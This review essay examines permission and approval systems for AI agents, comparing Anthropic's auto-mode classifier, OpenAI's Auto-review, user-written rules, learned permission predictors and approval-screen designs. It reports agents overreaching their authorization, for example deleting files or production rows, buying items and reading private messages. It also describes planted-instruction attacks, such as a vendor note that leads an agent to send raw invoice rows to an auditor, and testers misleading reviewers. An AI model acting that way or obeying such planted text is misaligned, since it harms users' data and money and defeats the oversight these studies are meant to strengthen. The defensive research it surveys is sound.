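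The unreviewed file edits explain only part of the difference. Without them, the miss rate falls from 81.0% to 70.3%, which is still about four times Anthropic's figure.

The two tests also define errors differently. Anthropic counted dangerous actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, while Ji and colleagues counted any change to an item outside the authorized set, even on a test system where the damage might be small. A user who cares only about serious damage would consider some of those 115 misses unimportant.

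Small choices in a test can change an error rate considerably. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of approvals for sensitive agent actions, had models review harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The models refused 16% of them, but only about 2% excluding the effect of placeholder text in the test material.

The position of an instruction matters too. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of several defenses for agents, put the tested action in the system prompt, the developer's background instructions to the model. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is consistent with the rule that an explicit request can lift a soft denial, but a test written as direct user requests could mostly measure how well the classifier follows them.

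Results also depend on the model behind the classifier. Anthropic's March figures are for Sonnet 4.6, while the current default is Sonnet 5. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so it didn't test the product as most people use it.

Anthropic has also changed what it wants the classifier to block. In March, the default rules prohibited uploading code directly to a project's main branch. The current rules allow it in the repository the user is working in, unless the content breaks another rule. Blocking an upload that was correctly blocked in March could therefore count as a false positive now. Meanwhile, the documented list of blocked actions has grown to more than forty entries. Without a fixed set of labels, nobody can tell from the error rates alone whether the classifier has improved.

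### Anthropic's later evidence

In August, Anthropic reported better results against deliberate attacks. It had worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared successful attacks, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information in response, such as whether a repository was public and whether the project contained unsaved work that a command would destroy.

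The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never received. It caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

The announcement gives no false positive rate for the improved classifier in this test, so the lower miss rate alone doesn't show that it became more accurate. The announcement also gives no new result for the 52 cases of real overreach. A real improvement is still plausible, because the additional information fills some of the gaps Anthropic created by removing tool results.

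In a second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

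This supports auto mode only if the two groups were otherwise comparable. At the time, users had to choose auto mode, and they may have chosen it for safer work. For example, the Gusto engineer approves each action by hand when he works on production systems, which would add dangerous sessions to the manual group. Anthropic didn't randomly assign sessions to the modes, and the announcement doesn't mention any adjustment for the type of work.

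The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, severe harm would be equally common in both modes overall. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions. It also doesn't say whether users approved the harmful actions in manual sessions when prompted or saved exceptions let them run without a prompt, which would be the most useful detail for judging exceptions.

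### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex has a similar reviewer called Auto-review, a separate agent that decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues developed Auto-review at OpenAI and describe its use there in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026).

In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual mode would have interrupted the user for all 720, so the authors describe auto-review as causing roughly 200 times fewer stops.

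Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved by hand. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals, since people also approve harmful requests by habit, so 0.9% is not quite a false positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it covers only requests to leave the sandbox. Auto-review refused about 0.07% of all actions.

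OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and missed 9.7%. This miss rate isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 17%, which Anthropic measured on real cases. OpenAI used artificial cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

The seven refusals also give a rough upper limit on the base rate. If Auto-review caught about 90% of harmful requests, the 720 requests included at most about eight harmful ones, which is fewer than one per thousand actions. At that rate, only about 14% of auto mode's stops would be justified, half the share in the earlier example. The base-rate estimate leaves out harm inside the sandbox, and it would be higher if Auto-review caught a smaller share of real cases than of artificial ones.

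The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its reviewer typically receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts. It should therefore be better at checking whose files or computing tasks an action affects, but it is also exposed to misleading material that Claude Code withholds from its classifier. In some cases, OpenAI's own testers were able to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

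Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. A user can override a refusal, but the override covers only one retry of exactly the same action and leaves no lasting exception to remove later. Auto-review also examines the retry and may refuse it again.

Codex users can still bypass the reviewer with saved rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, and Anthropic found much the same among its customers. OpenAI warns that broad rules often remove the boundary Auto-review is supposed to guard, and recommends precise rules for routine commands such as those that run tests.

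Other users switch off both the sandbox and the reviewer. After investigating a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the deletions happened most often in full access mode without Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). These reports are too few to show how often Auto-review would have prevented the deletions.

The only direct comparison of the two reviewers is a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The test exposed agents to 72 situations with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode, so the models resisted nearly all the attempts without a classifier, and the test is weak evidence of what auto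 mode adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 19.03% with full access, which suggests that Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published these results.

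## Letting users write the rules in advance: an experiment with 113 people

A permission classifier makes decisions for users based on criteria they mostly didn't write. Users could instead set their own rules before the agent starts, in plain terms such as spending money or deleting something. This would let them decide when they have time, rather than in the middle of other work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an August 2026 study by Ting Yan, found that in its experiment such rules protected people less than either a prompt for every action or review by a model.

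### A simulated day with seven unwanted actions

Yan recruited people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through one scripted day with no attacker involved. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

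One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed each action before the study. It let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven instances of overreach. The model never blocked an action, so this wasn't a test of Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks actions on its own.

The third group first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. Participants set each rule to "allow" (the assistant acts automatically), "ask" (it asks first) or "never". Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

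| | Approved every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjusting for the action and the order of presentation, Yan estimated that people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). About 1.4 more unwanted actions per person went ahead as a result. People who wrote rules also blocked 14.5 points less overreach than the model review group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead under every design, so the other two groups didn't block more overreach by refusing everything.

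Writing rules removed about 40% of the prompts but saved only 13 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. People in the third group spent about 98 seconds each on prompts, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for writing the rules. Yan expects the savings to grow over time because users write the rules only once. If they left their rules unchanged, they would spend about 44 seconds less on a second day like this one than if they approved every action.

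### Where the overreach got through

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. Most of the rules therefore decided nothing in advance, and most of the overreach reached a prompt:

| Rule | Overreach covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
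| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

This group's weak protection came from approvals at the prompt, where participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran. Blocking the other 15, which ran under allow rules, would have brought the share of unwanted actions stopped to only 46%, still less than in either of the other groups. If participants had refused unwanted actions at the prompt as often as people who had to decide on every action, they would have stopped 61%, slightly more than that group did.

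How well the few firm rules worked depended on what their category covered. Both private-data actions in the script were overreach, so the ten "never" rules for private data blocked 20 unwanted actions and no necessary ones. The other three categories mixed necessary and unwanted actions. For example, "send or publish" covered both a reply to a dinner host and a public post about the trip. By subtraction from Yan's counts, the six "never" rules in these categories blocked 11 unwanted and 11 necessary actions. The ten allow rules removed 17 prompts for necessary actions but let 15 unwanted actions run.

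Rules this broad give people a good reason to choose "ask", and Yan suggests narrower ones based on the recipient, the amount or the purpose. However, 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, where "never" would have had no downside for them. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule.

### Why people approved more under their own rules

People who had written rules approved each of the seven unwanted actions more often than either of the other groups did. Four of them show the range:

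| Approved at the prompt | Approved every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Many people would consider the call to the airport helpful, so its label is debatable. Excluding that call, the overall approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, and the pattern is the same.

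A selection effect explains a small part of the difference. People with their own rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so the most cautious, who had chosen "never", got no prompt to refuse. If every automatic block counts as a refusal and every automatic run as an approval, the group's approval rate falls from 67% to 60%, still above the 40% among people who were asked about every action.

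Approval fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because this group had fewer prompts than the people who approved everything. Writing the rules may have made participants feel that they had already taken care of safety. They may also have read each prompt as a sign that the assistant was following their instructions, and so trusted it more. These are guesses, and Yan says the data can't identify the cause. The designs differed in several ways. Giving some participants four ready-made "ask" rules would show whether writing the rules matters.

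The participants themselves wouldn't have noticed the problem. All three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them.

Comparing the first two groups also gives a rough test of whether people catch more bad requests when those are more common. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts for people who approved every action and 70% for people with model review. The second group refused slightly less of it, though the difference could be due to chance. Fewer harmless prompts didn't noticeably improve attention here. But overreach is far rarer in real use, where the prevalence effect should matter most. Participants in the second group also knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure.

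### How much weight the experiment can bear

Nobody in the simulation could lose real money or data, and the session took about 11 minutes. People who live with their rules for months might revise them after a bad experience or stop reading prompts. The four broad categories may also have produced more "ask" rules than a more flexible system would.

Yan assigned the first participants to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the group with its own rules, which was short of participants. Of that group's 35 members, 16 came from the random phase. When Yan analyzed just the 94 valid participants from that phase, the gaps between this group and the other two were larger, at 25.0 points for approving every action and 19.0 points for model review. The later recruits therefore didn't create the effect, though 16 people are too few for a precise estimate.

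Yan is the study's only author and had no access to an ethics review board. But no company that sells agents funded the work, and Yan registered the main analyses in advance. The counts of rules and approvals, which indicate that the problem arises at the prompt, come from an exploratory analysis that a second study should repeat.

### Sorting tools by what they do

A rule about deletion works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. Yan separately built a program that sits between the agent and its MCP tools and enforces such rules. The program uses Claude Sonnet 5 to sort each tool by its consequences, based on the tool's name, description and list of inputs. The experiment with people didn't depend on this sorting, because Yan had fixed the category of every action beforehand.

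Three people labeled 120 tools, some chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. The mapper identified the main action for 90% of the 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, and the complete set of labels for 69%.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The mapper missed 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked and stopped 4% of the others. Sending tools to the user when the mapper was uncertain changed both error rates:

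| | Follow the mapper's label | Ask the user when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the rule should block that pass without review | 14% | 11% |
| Other tools stopped or sent to the user | 4% | 7% |

The change lowers the miss rate by three points and raises the false positive rate by three points, but the increase affects more calls when most calls are harmless. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 1,000 tool calls fall under the "never" rule and that it uses all its tools equally often. The change would then send the user three more forbidden calls and 27 more harmless ones. The user could still approve the forbidden calls. If users refused them as rarely as participants with their own rules refused overreach, they would stop only one of the three.

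The effect was small because the mapper assigned high confidence scores to most of its mistakes. Only three of the 120 tools fell below its confidence threshold. A higher threshold would catch more errors but also send more harmless tools to the user. When Yan had the mapper classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs, and some of these had confidence scores above the threshold.

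The mapper also evaluates each tool only once, without access to the details of individual calls, so a tool that can both read and delete files gets the same treatment for both. Yan considers the mapper too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself, and didn't test it against tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

### Predicting what a user would share

Most people in Yan's experiment avoided firm rules, but software could infer rules from their past answers. The simplest method repeats an answer when the same request comes up again. Michael and Roesner describe two systems, IsolateGPT and GAAP, that store each decision as a rule and apply it to later requests. Prediction uses past answers to infer how the user would answer requests they have never seen.

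Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this for personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people to imagine training an assistant and to decide which data it could share with which tool, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. Participants could choose to always share, share once, refuse once or never share. The researchers trained and tested their predictor on the "always" and "never" answers, which comprised 7,563 decisions from 181 people.

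The predictor combines two methods. A language model predicts a user's next decision from their earlier ones and from details such as age and attitude to privacy. Collaborative filtering, which many recommendation systems use, predicts a user's decision from those of people who have answered similarly. The language model receives the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering as additional examples.

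The combined predictor matched 85.1% of the decisions, but a program that always shared would have matched 69.3%, because users allowed sharing that often. The predictor matched only 66.9% without past decisions from the user, and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries.

Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the predictor decided only the cases it was most confident about, but it then left most requests to the user. For every 1,000 requests, the results imply:

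| | Decide everything | Decide only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 1,000 | 259 |
| Wrong decisions | 149 | about 15 |
| Left to the user | 0 | 741 |

Nearly a third of the 149 errors would share data the user wanted to withhold. These errors are more serious because a user can correct a wrong refusal but can't take back data that a tool has already sent.

The predictor did worst with people whose answers varied. One user was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home but not about finances, shopping or social life. This is a reasonable preference, yet the predictor matched only 49% of that user's decisions. It matched 98% for another user, who nearly always gave the same answer. But someone like that hardly needs a predictor, because they could save one general rule instead.

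The accuracy figure also measures only how well the predictor reproduces people's answers, including their mistakes. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data that participants wrongly believed it needed, they shared the data about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues apparently left such requests out of the accuracy test, so the 85.1% may not apply to an agent that asks for data it doesn't need. The training data were also better than a real product would have, because participants had just answered questions about privacy and each permission question came with a warning. People would probably consider their approvals less carefully in the middle of a working day.

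### Learning when to ask a developer

Hedwig, a coding agent that Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, present as a prototype, learns how often to consult its user. Developers can write hard limits, such as a ban on editing certain folders, and the program enforces these first. A statistical model called logistic regression then scores every other action from 13 features, including the size of the change, how sensitive it is, and how often the user has approved or denied similar actions. In the usual form of this method, the score p is:

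**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))**

Here x stands for the features, w for the weight of each and b for a constant. Hedwig runs an action silently if its score is above 0.90. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it runs the action but lists it for later inspection. Below 0.20, it asks the user. After each decision, it adjusts the weights, in the standard version by this rule:

**w ← w + η(y − p)x**

The outcome y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and η sets the step size. An approval therefore raises the score of similar actions whether or not the user read the request. At a score of 0.9, a denial changes the weights nine times as much as an approval, which gives some protection against careless approvals. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, but Shukla and colleagues don't test whether this lets it discount habitual approvals.

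A second mechanism offers less protection. If a user has approved at least 90% of past actions, Hedwig infers that they prefer fewer check-ins. By Anthropic's figures, the typical Claude Code user would meet that threshold, whether or not they read the requests.

The evaluation was small and involved no real users. The researchers trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious and a permissive developer, then had it perform two programming tasks with 11 changes to files. Another model labeled four of the changes as ones the cautious developer would want to approve. Hedwig requested approval for all four and for two others, giving it a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.67. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, requested approval for two of the four and nothing else. This comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. Hedwig also checked in four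 times with the permissive developer, when it should not have checked in at all.

The trained weights raise doubts about what Hedwig learned. The cautious developer refused risky kinds of change, such as changes to the program's public interface. Yet by the paper's own definition of the weights, training made such risk count more in favor of automatic approval. For the permissive developer, training had the opposite effect. Other features may have offset this, but the weights would mislead a user who inspected them.

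Hedwig makes it easy to undo what it has learned. A developer can withdraw trust for one topic, such as changes to the public interface, without losing the rest of the history. Hedwig will then ask about every change on that topic, however many the developer approved before.

### Approvals aren't the same as preferences

The warning from Salerno and colleagues that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline applies to Hedwig and the data-sharing predictor alike. How serious this is depends on how often a user refuses requests they don't want. Let r be the share of unwanted requests that the user refuses, and f the share of wanted requests that the user refuses anyway. If each approval is independent, n approvals change the odds that the user doesn't want this kind of action as follows:

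**odds after n approvals = initial odds × [(1 − r) / (1 − f)]ⁿ**

People who were asked to approve each action in Yan's experiment had an r of about 60% and an f of about 6%. Five approvals from such a user would reduce the odds about 70-fold, which is good evidence of a preference. Anthropic's testers had an r of 13.6%. With an f of 3%, taken from the refusal rate in ordinary use, five approvals would reduce the odds by less than half. The true reduction would be smaller, because someone who approves one request without reading it will probably do the same with the next. For these testers, a single refusal would outweigh about 13 approvals.

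Before the simulated day, Yan's participants answered questions about sample actions. Later, 56 prompts concerned overreach of a kind the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. A system that learned from these approvals would have inferred the opposite of what the same people had said minutes earlier. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details, so their earlier answers aren't a perfect record of their preferences either.

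In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) compared six permission assistants in three scenarios, using three kinds of simulated user. As Yan describes it, one of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. The tests showed that such a rule may not fit a later case. Brigham and colleagues found no design that worked best everywhere and concluded that designers must take permission fatigue into account. They also report that AI help can reduce the mental effort of deciding, but simulated users can provide only limited evidence of that.

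Yan proposes that software should suggest a rule when it detects a pattern and let the user confirm it. For example, after several approved messages to the same person, it could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. The user would then see the rule before it took effect, unlike when a system silently adjusts its weights. But the suggestion is itself a prompt, and a user who approved the messages out of habit may accept the rule out of habit too.

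## What the approval screen shows: an experiment with four designs

In Yan's experiment, people with their own rules personally approved most of the unwanted actions that went ahead. A better approval prompt might have helped them, since users can recognize a harmful request only if the screen shows what makes it harmful.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes harmful requests that look harmless in an ordinary approval prompt. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name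 is ordinary. The request breaks the user's limit only because the agent put raw invoice rows in the file several steps earlier.

The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation is visible in the request itself, for example when the recipient is prohibited. Saved exceptions make cumulative violations worse. An allow rule for messages to the auditor would let the agent send the file without a prompt, because the rule checks the recipient but not where the contents came from.

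### The four screens

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways to present such a request:

- **Short description:** a brief statement of the action, as in a conventional prompt.
- **Exact arguments:** the same, plus the details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Full log:** the exact arguments, the user's original limits and every earlier step in order of time.
- **Consequence screen:** the same facts as the full log, arranged around the effect of the action.

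In the invoice example, the consequence screen quotes the user's limit at the top and shows the file's history beside the pending transfer. A statement just above the buttons says that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The user can open the log entries that support this statement. The user has to judge whether the transfer breaks the limit, because a verdict on the screen would have given this group information that the full log lacked.

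The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Time for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27 min |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 39 min |
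| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 64 min |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 55 min |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points between the short description and the consequence screen. Additional information accounts for 22.5 of those points and the new arrangement for the other 8.3. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated the effect of the arrangement at −7.9 points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8), so it may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. It more clearly saved time, about five seconds per decision compared with the full log.

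Approvals of harmless requests also fell, so people may partly have become readier to refuse any request. Signal detection theory can separate this effect from better judgment. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones, rose from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the consequence screen. The criterion (c), which measures how much evidence people need before they refuse, fell from about 0.75 to 0.19. If people with the short description had refused harmless requests as often as those with the consequence screen, they would still have approved about 43% of the unsafe ones. By this estimate, greater readiness to refuse explains about 12 points of the 31-point drop in unsafe approvals, and better judgment explains about 19.

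### Doubts about the size of the gain

The short description and the exact arguments left out the user's original limits. Real users write their own limits and may remember them, so repeating the limits on the screen might help them less than it helped volunteers judging someone else's task.

The unsafe requests also seem to have contained unintended clues, which real requests may not contain. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests were cumulative violations, which by definition nobody can recognize from the request alone. If all four groups had this mix, people who saw only the exact arguments refused at least 35% of the cumulative violations (28 of 80), but only 10% of harmless requests.

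The consequence screen didn't help with every kind of violation. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the consequence screen, the same number as with the full log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short to explain such a chain. They were testing their own design and hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

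Most importantly, half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, while in real use the share is probably closer to one in a thousand. People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. The volunteers also made only 12 decisions each, too few for their attention to decline as it may over a long session. In ordinary work, people would probably approve a larger share of unsafe requests with all four screens, and nobody knows whether the differences between the screens would remain as large.

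### The price of 17 more seconds

At 100 prompts a day, the consequence screen would take 28 minutes longer than the short description, and the full log 37 minutes longer. The difference could be greater in practice, because people in Yan's experiment spent only about eight seconds on each prompt. Few users would accept an extra half hour of reading every day. They would more likely skim, which would remove much of the screen's benefit.

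Whether the time is well spent depends on how common harmful requests are. Let t be the added time per prompt, q the share of prompts that are harmful, and g the increase in the share of harmful requests that the user refuses:

**added time per additional harmful action stopped = t / (q × g)**

With t at 16.9 seconds, g at 30.8% and q at one in a thousand, stopping one more harmful action would take about 15 hours of reading, and the user would also refuse about 190 more harmless requests. With q at one in a hundred, the reading time falls to 1.5 hours and the extra refusals to about 19. These estimates assume that g stays the same when harmful requests are rare, which is optimistic.

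Spending fifteen hours is reasonable to prevent the deletion of a production database, but not to prevent a bad edit that the user can reverse in a minute. A detailed screen therefore suits a few serious decisions, such as payments, changes to production systems and the release of confidential data. Five such decisions a day would add less than a minute and a half.

Software would still have to identify the serious decisions. Sending report.csv to an approved auditor looks routine, so a product that chose the approval screen by action type might show only the short description.

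### The monitor behind the screen

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that could make this choice. It records the agent's tool calls instead of relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which sources each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to write it. That history alone can't settle the invoice case, since a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor also checks how the agent produced the file against the user's limits. It classifies each action as allowed, a violation or, when its records are incomplete, unknown.

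In a test on 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, classified six as unknown and missed seven. Of 120 harmless actions, it flagged five and classified two as unknown. People with the consequence screen refused 91 of 120 unsafe requests and 17 of 120 harmless ones. The monitor was apparently more accurate than the people it was meant to inform, but the comparison is rough because the cases were different. The researchers suggest that the monitor block clear violations itself and ask the user about unknown cases.

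That division of work has limits. If one action in a thousand is harmful, only about 2% of the monitor's flags would be correct, so most of the actions it blocked automatically would be harmless. The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent does. When the researchers removed part of the record and blocked every unknown action, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

A mistaken statement on the consequence screen could also reassure a user who would otherwise have been suspicious. The volunteers saw only correct statements, and Hossain and colleagues call for a test with incorrect ones. They cite Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), who found that a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

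### Six design choices

Wang and colleagues classify approval prompts by six choices, one of which is the content of the screen. They cataloged products and research systems but didn't test any of the designs. Besides the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the most direct evidence comes from *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a study of the timing of checks.

| Design choice | Examples | Experiments with people |
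|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A command, a file change, a whole plan | No controlled comparison found |
| How much one approval covers | One call, one tool, a whole session | Indirect, from the Conleash study |
| When the agent asks | Before every action, or only before risky ones | Zhou and colleagues, on time and preference |
| Which answers the prompt offers | Yes or no, "always allow", edit first | None found for agents |
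| How the product reduces prompts | Saved approvals, screening by risk | Yan, on model review and users' own rules |
| What the screen shows | A bare question, the command, an explanation | Hossain and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues found that products show the most information in their least common prompts. A user reviewing a file change often sees every altered line, but a prompt for a single command, by far the most common kind, usually shows only the command. ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of the agent Manus asked for permission with almost no context. Most daily approvals therefore resemble the two screens that performed worst in the experiment.

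Many users read only part of what a prompt shows. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they check the file named in the request, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. In the invoice example, none of these would reveal the problem.

### Approving a plan or a single action

In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. The number of choices in a plan could account for that gap. Suppose that a plan contains k separate choices and that the user objects to each with the same 3% probability as to a single request. The probability of rejecting the plan is then:

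**1 − 0.97ᵏ**

This reaches 39% at about 16 choices, so a plan with that many choices would explain the whole gap even if users were no more attentive. Users may also reject a plan simply to get a better one, before the agent has done any work. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans contained something harmful.

Some products and research systems nevertheless rely on plans. Wang and colleagues describe two examples. ACE, a research design, replaces the prompts for individual steps with one decision on the plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code.

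One approval per task leaves the user more time for each decision, but it comes before the agent has read any outside material. The plan in the invoice example would have looked correct, because the agent went wrong only after it opened the vendor's note. Approving a plan can correct a misunderstanding at the start, but the agent can still depart from the plan later unless software enforces it.

A fair comparison would show one group of users a harmful step as part of a plan and another group the same step in a separate prompt, then count the refusals in each group.

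### When to ask

Many agents for office and web tasks work through a long series of steps and let the user check only the result. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, seven of eight participants disliked this. When the result was wrong, participants typically checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

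The researchers turned this pattern into a model that schedules checks to minimize the user's total time. If the user last checked after step i and will next check after step j, the expected time to finish the task is:

**T(i, j) = C + P₀ × M(j) + Σ Pₘ × [Dₘ + M(m − 1)]**

C is the time needed for the check, and P₀ is the probability that every step since the last check was correct. Pₘ is the probability that the first error occurred at step m, and Dₘ is the time needed to find it, correct it and redo the affected steps. M(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k. The sum runs over steps i + 1 to j. The program calculates T for every possible pair of checks, working backward from the end of the task, and picks the fastest schedule.

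Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person handled seven tasks, six of which contained an error. With checks during the task, the average time fell 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 people preferred this schedule. Checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

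Each check also took 38% less time than a single check at the end, because people had only the most recent steps to review. A long log of an agent's work might likewise be easier to review in sections, though Hossain and colleagues didn't test this.

These results apply only loosely to permission prompts. The checks came after the agent had acted, so they could catch a wrong item in a cart but couldn't prevent a deletion. The errors were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, and the researchers measured time and preference rather than approvals of harmful actions.

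The model also minimizes only time. In the shopping task, the agent had an 87.5% chance of completing each of eight steps correctly, so only about a third of runs would be free of errors. As agents become more reliable, each check saves less time, and the model schedules fewer of them. Fewer checks are sensible for a shopping cart, but this approach would remove the check before a rare and disastrous mistake. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

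### Defaults and wording

When a developer opens a project, coding agents also ask whether the developer trusts the folder. Answering yes can approve the project's own settings, including helper programs that start when the agent does. The user therefore grants a broad exception before the agent has proposed any action.

Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* compares these dialogs as of May 2026. All four tools preselected the answer that grants trust, but their dialogs differed in how much they explained. Gemini CLI listed the helper programs by name, Cursor CLI mentioned them in general terms, and Copilot CLI didn't mention them. Claude Code's dialog read, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" An earlier version had warned that the project could run code through such programs and had offered to trust the folder with them switched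 off, an option Anthropic later removed.

Anthropic holds that a user who trusts the folder consents to everything the project contains. The security company Adversa AI, which examined the dialogs, accepts this boundary but doubts that developers learn enough from the dialog about what they are agreeing to.

No experiment found so far measures how the wording or the preselected answer affects these decisions. Research on older dialogs suggests that both could matter. Hossain and colleagues cite a field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in which people tended to automatically accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Wang and colleagues point to browser certificate warnings, where the combination of simpler language, fewer warnings and safe defaults greatly improved people's responses. This example doesn't show how much the defaults alone contributed.

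If "no" were preselected, a developer who pressed Enter out of habit, without reading, would refuse a folder they meant to trust and have to answer again. That false positive takes a few seconds and happens once per project, so it interrupts the developer much less than an extra prompt for every command.

### How prominently to offer "always allow"

According to Wang and colleagues, prompts that can save an answer are the most common kind in current products. The choices vary. In the Claude chatbot that Michael and Roesner examined, users can set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets users edit an action before they approve it. In the invoice example, a user who had noticed the problem could have replaced the attachment without stopping the task.

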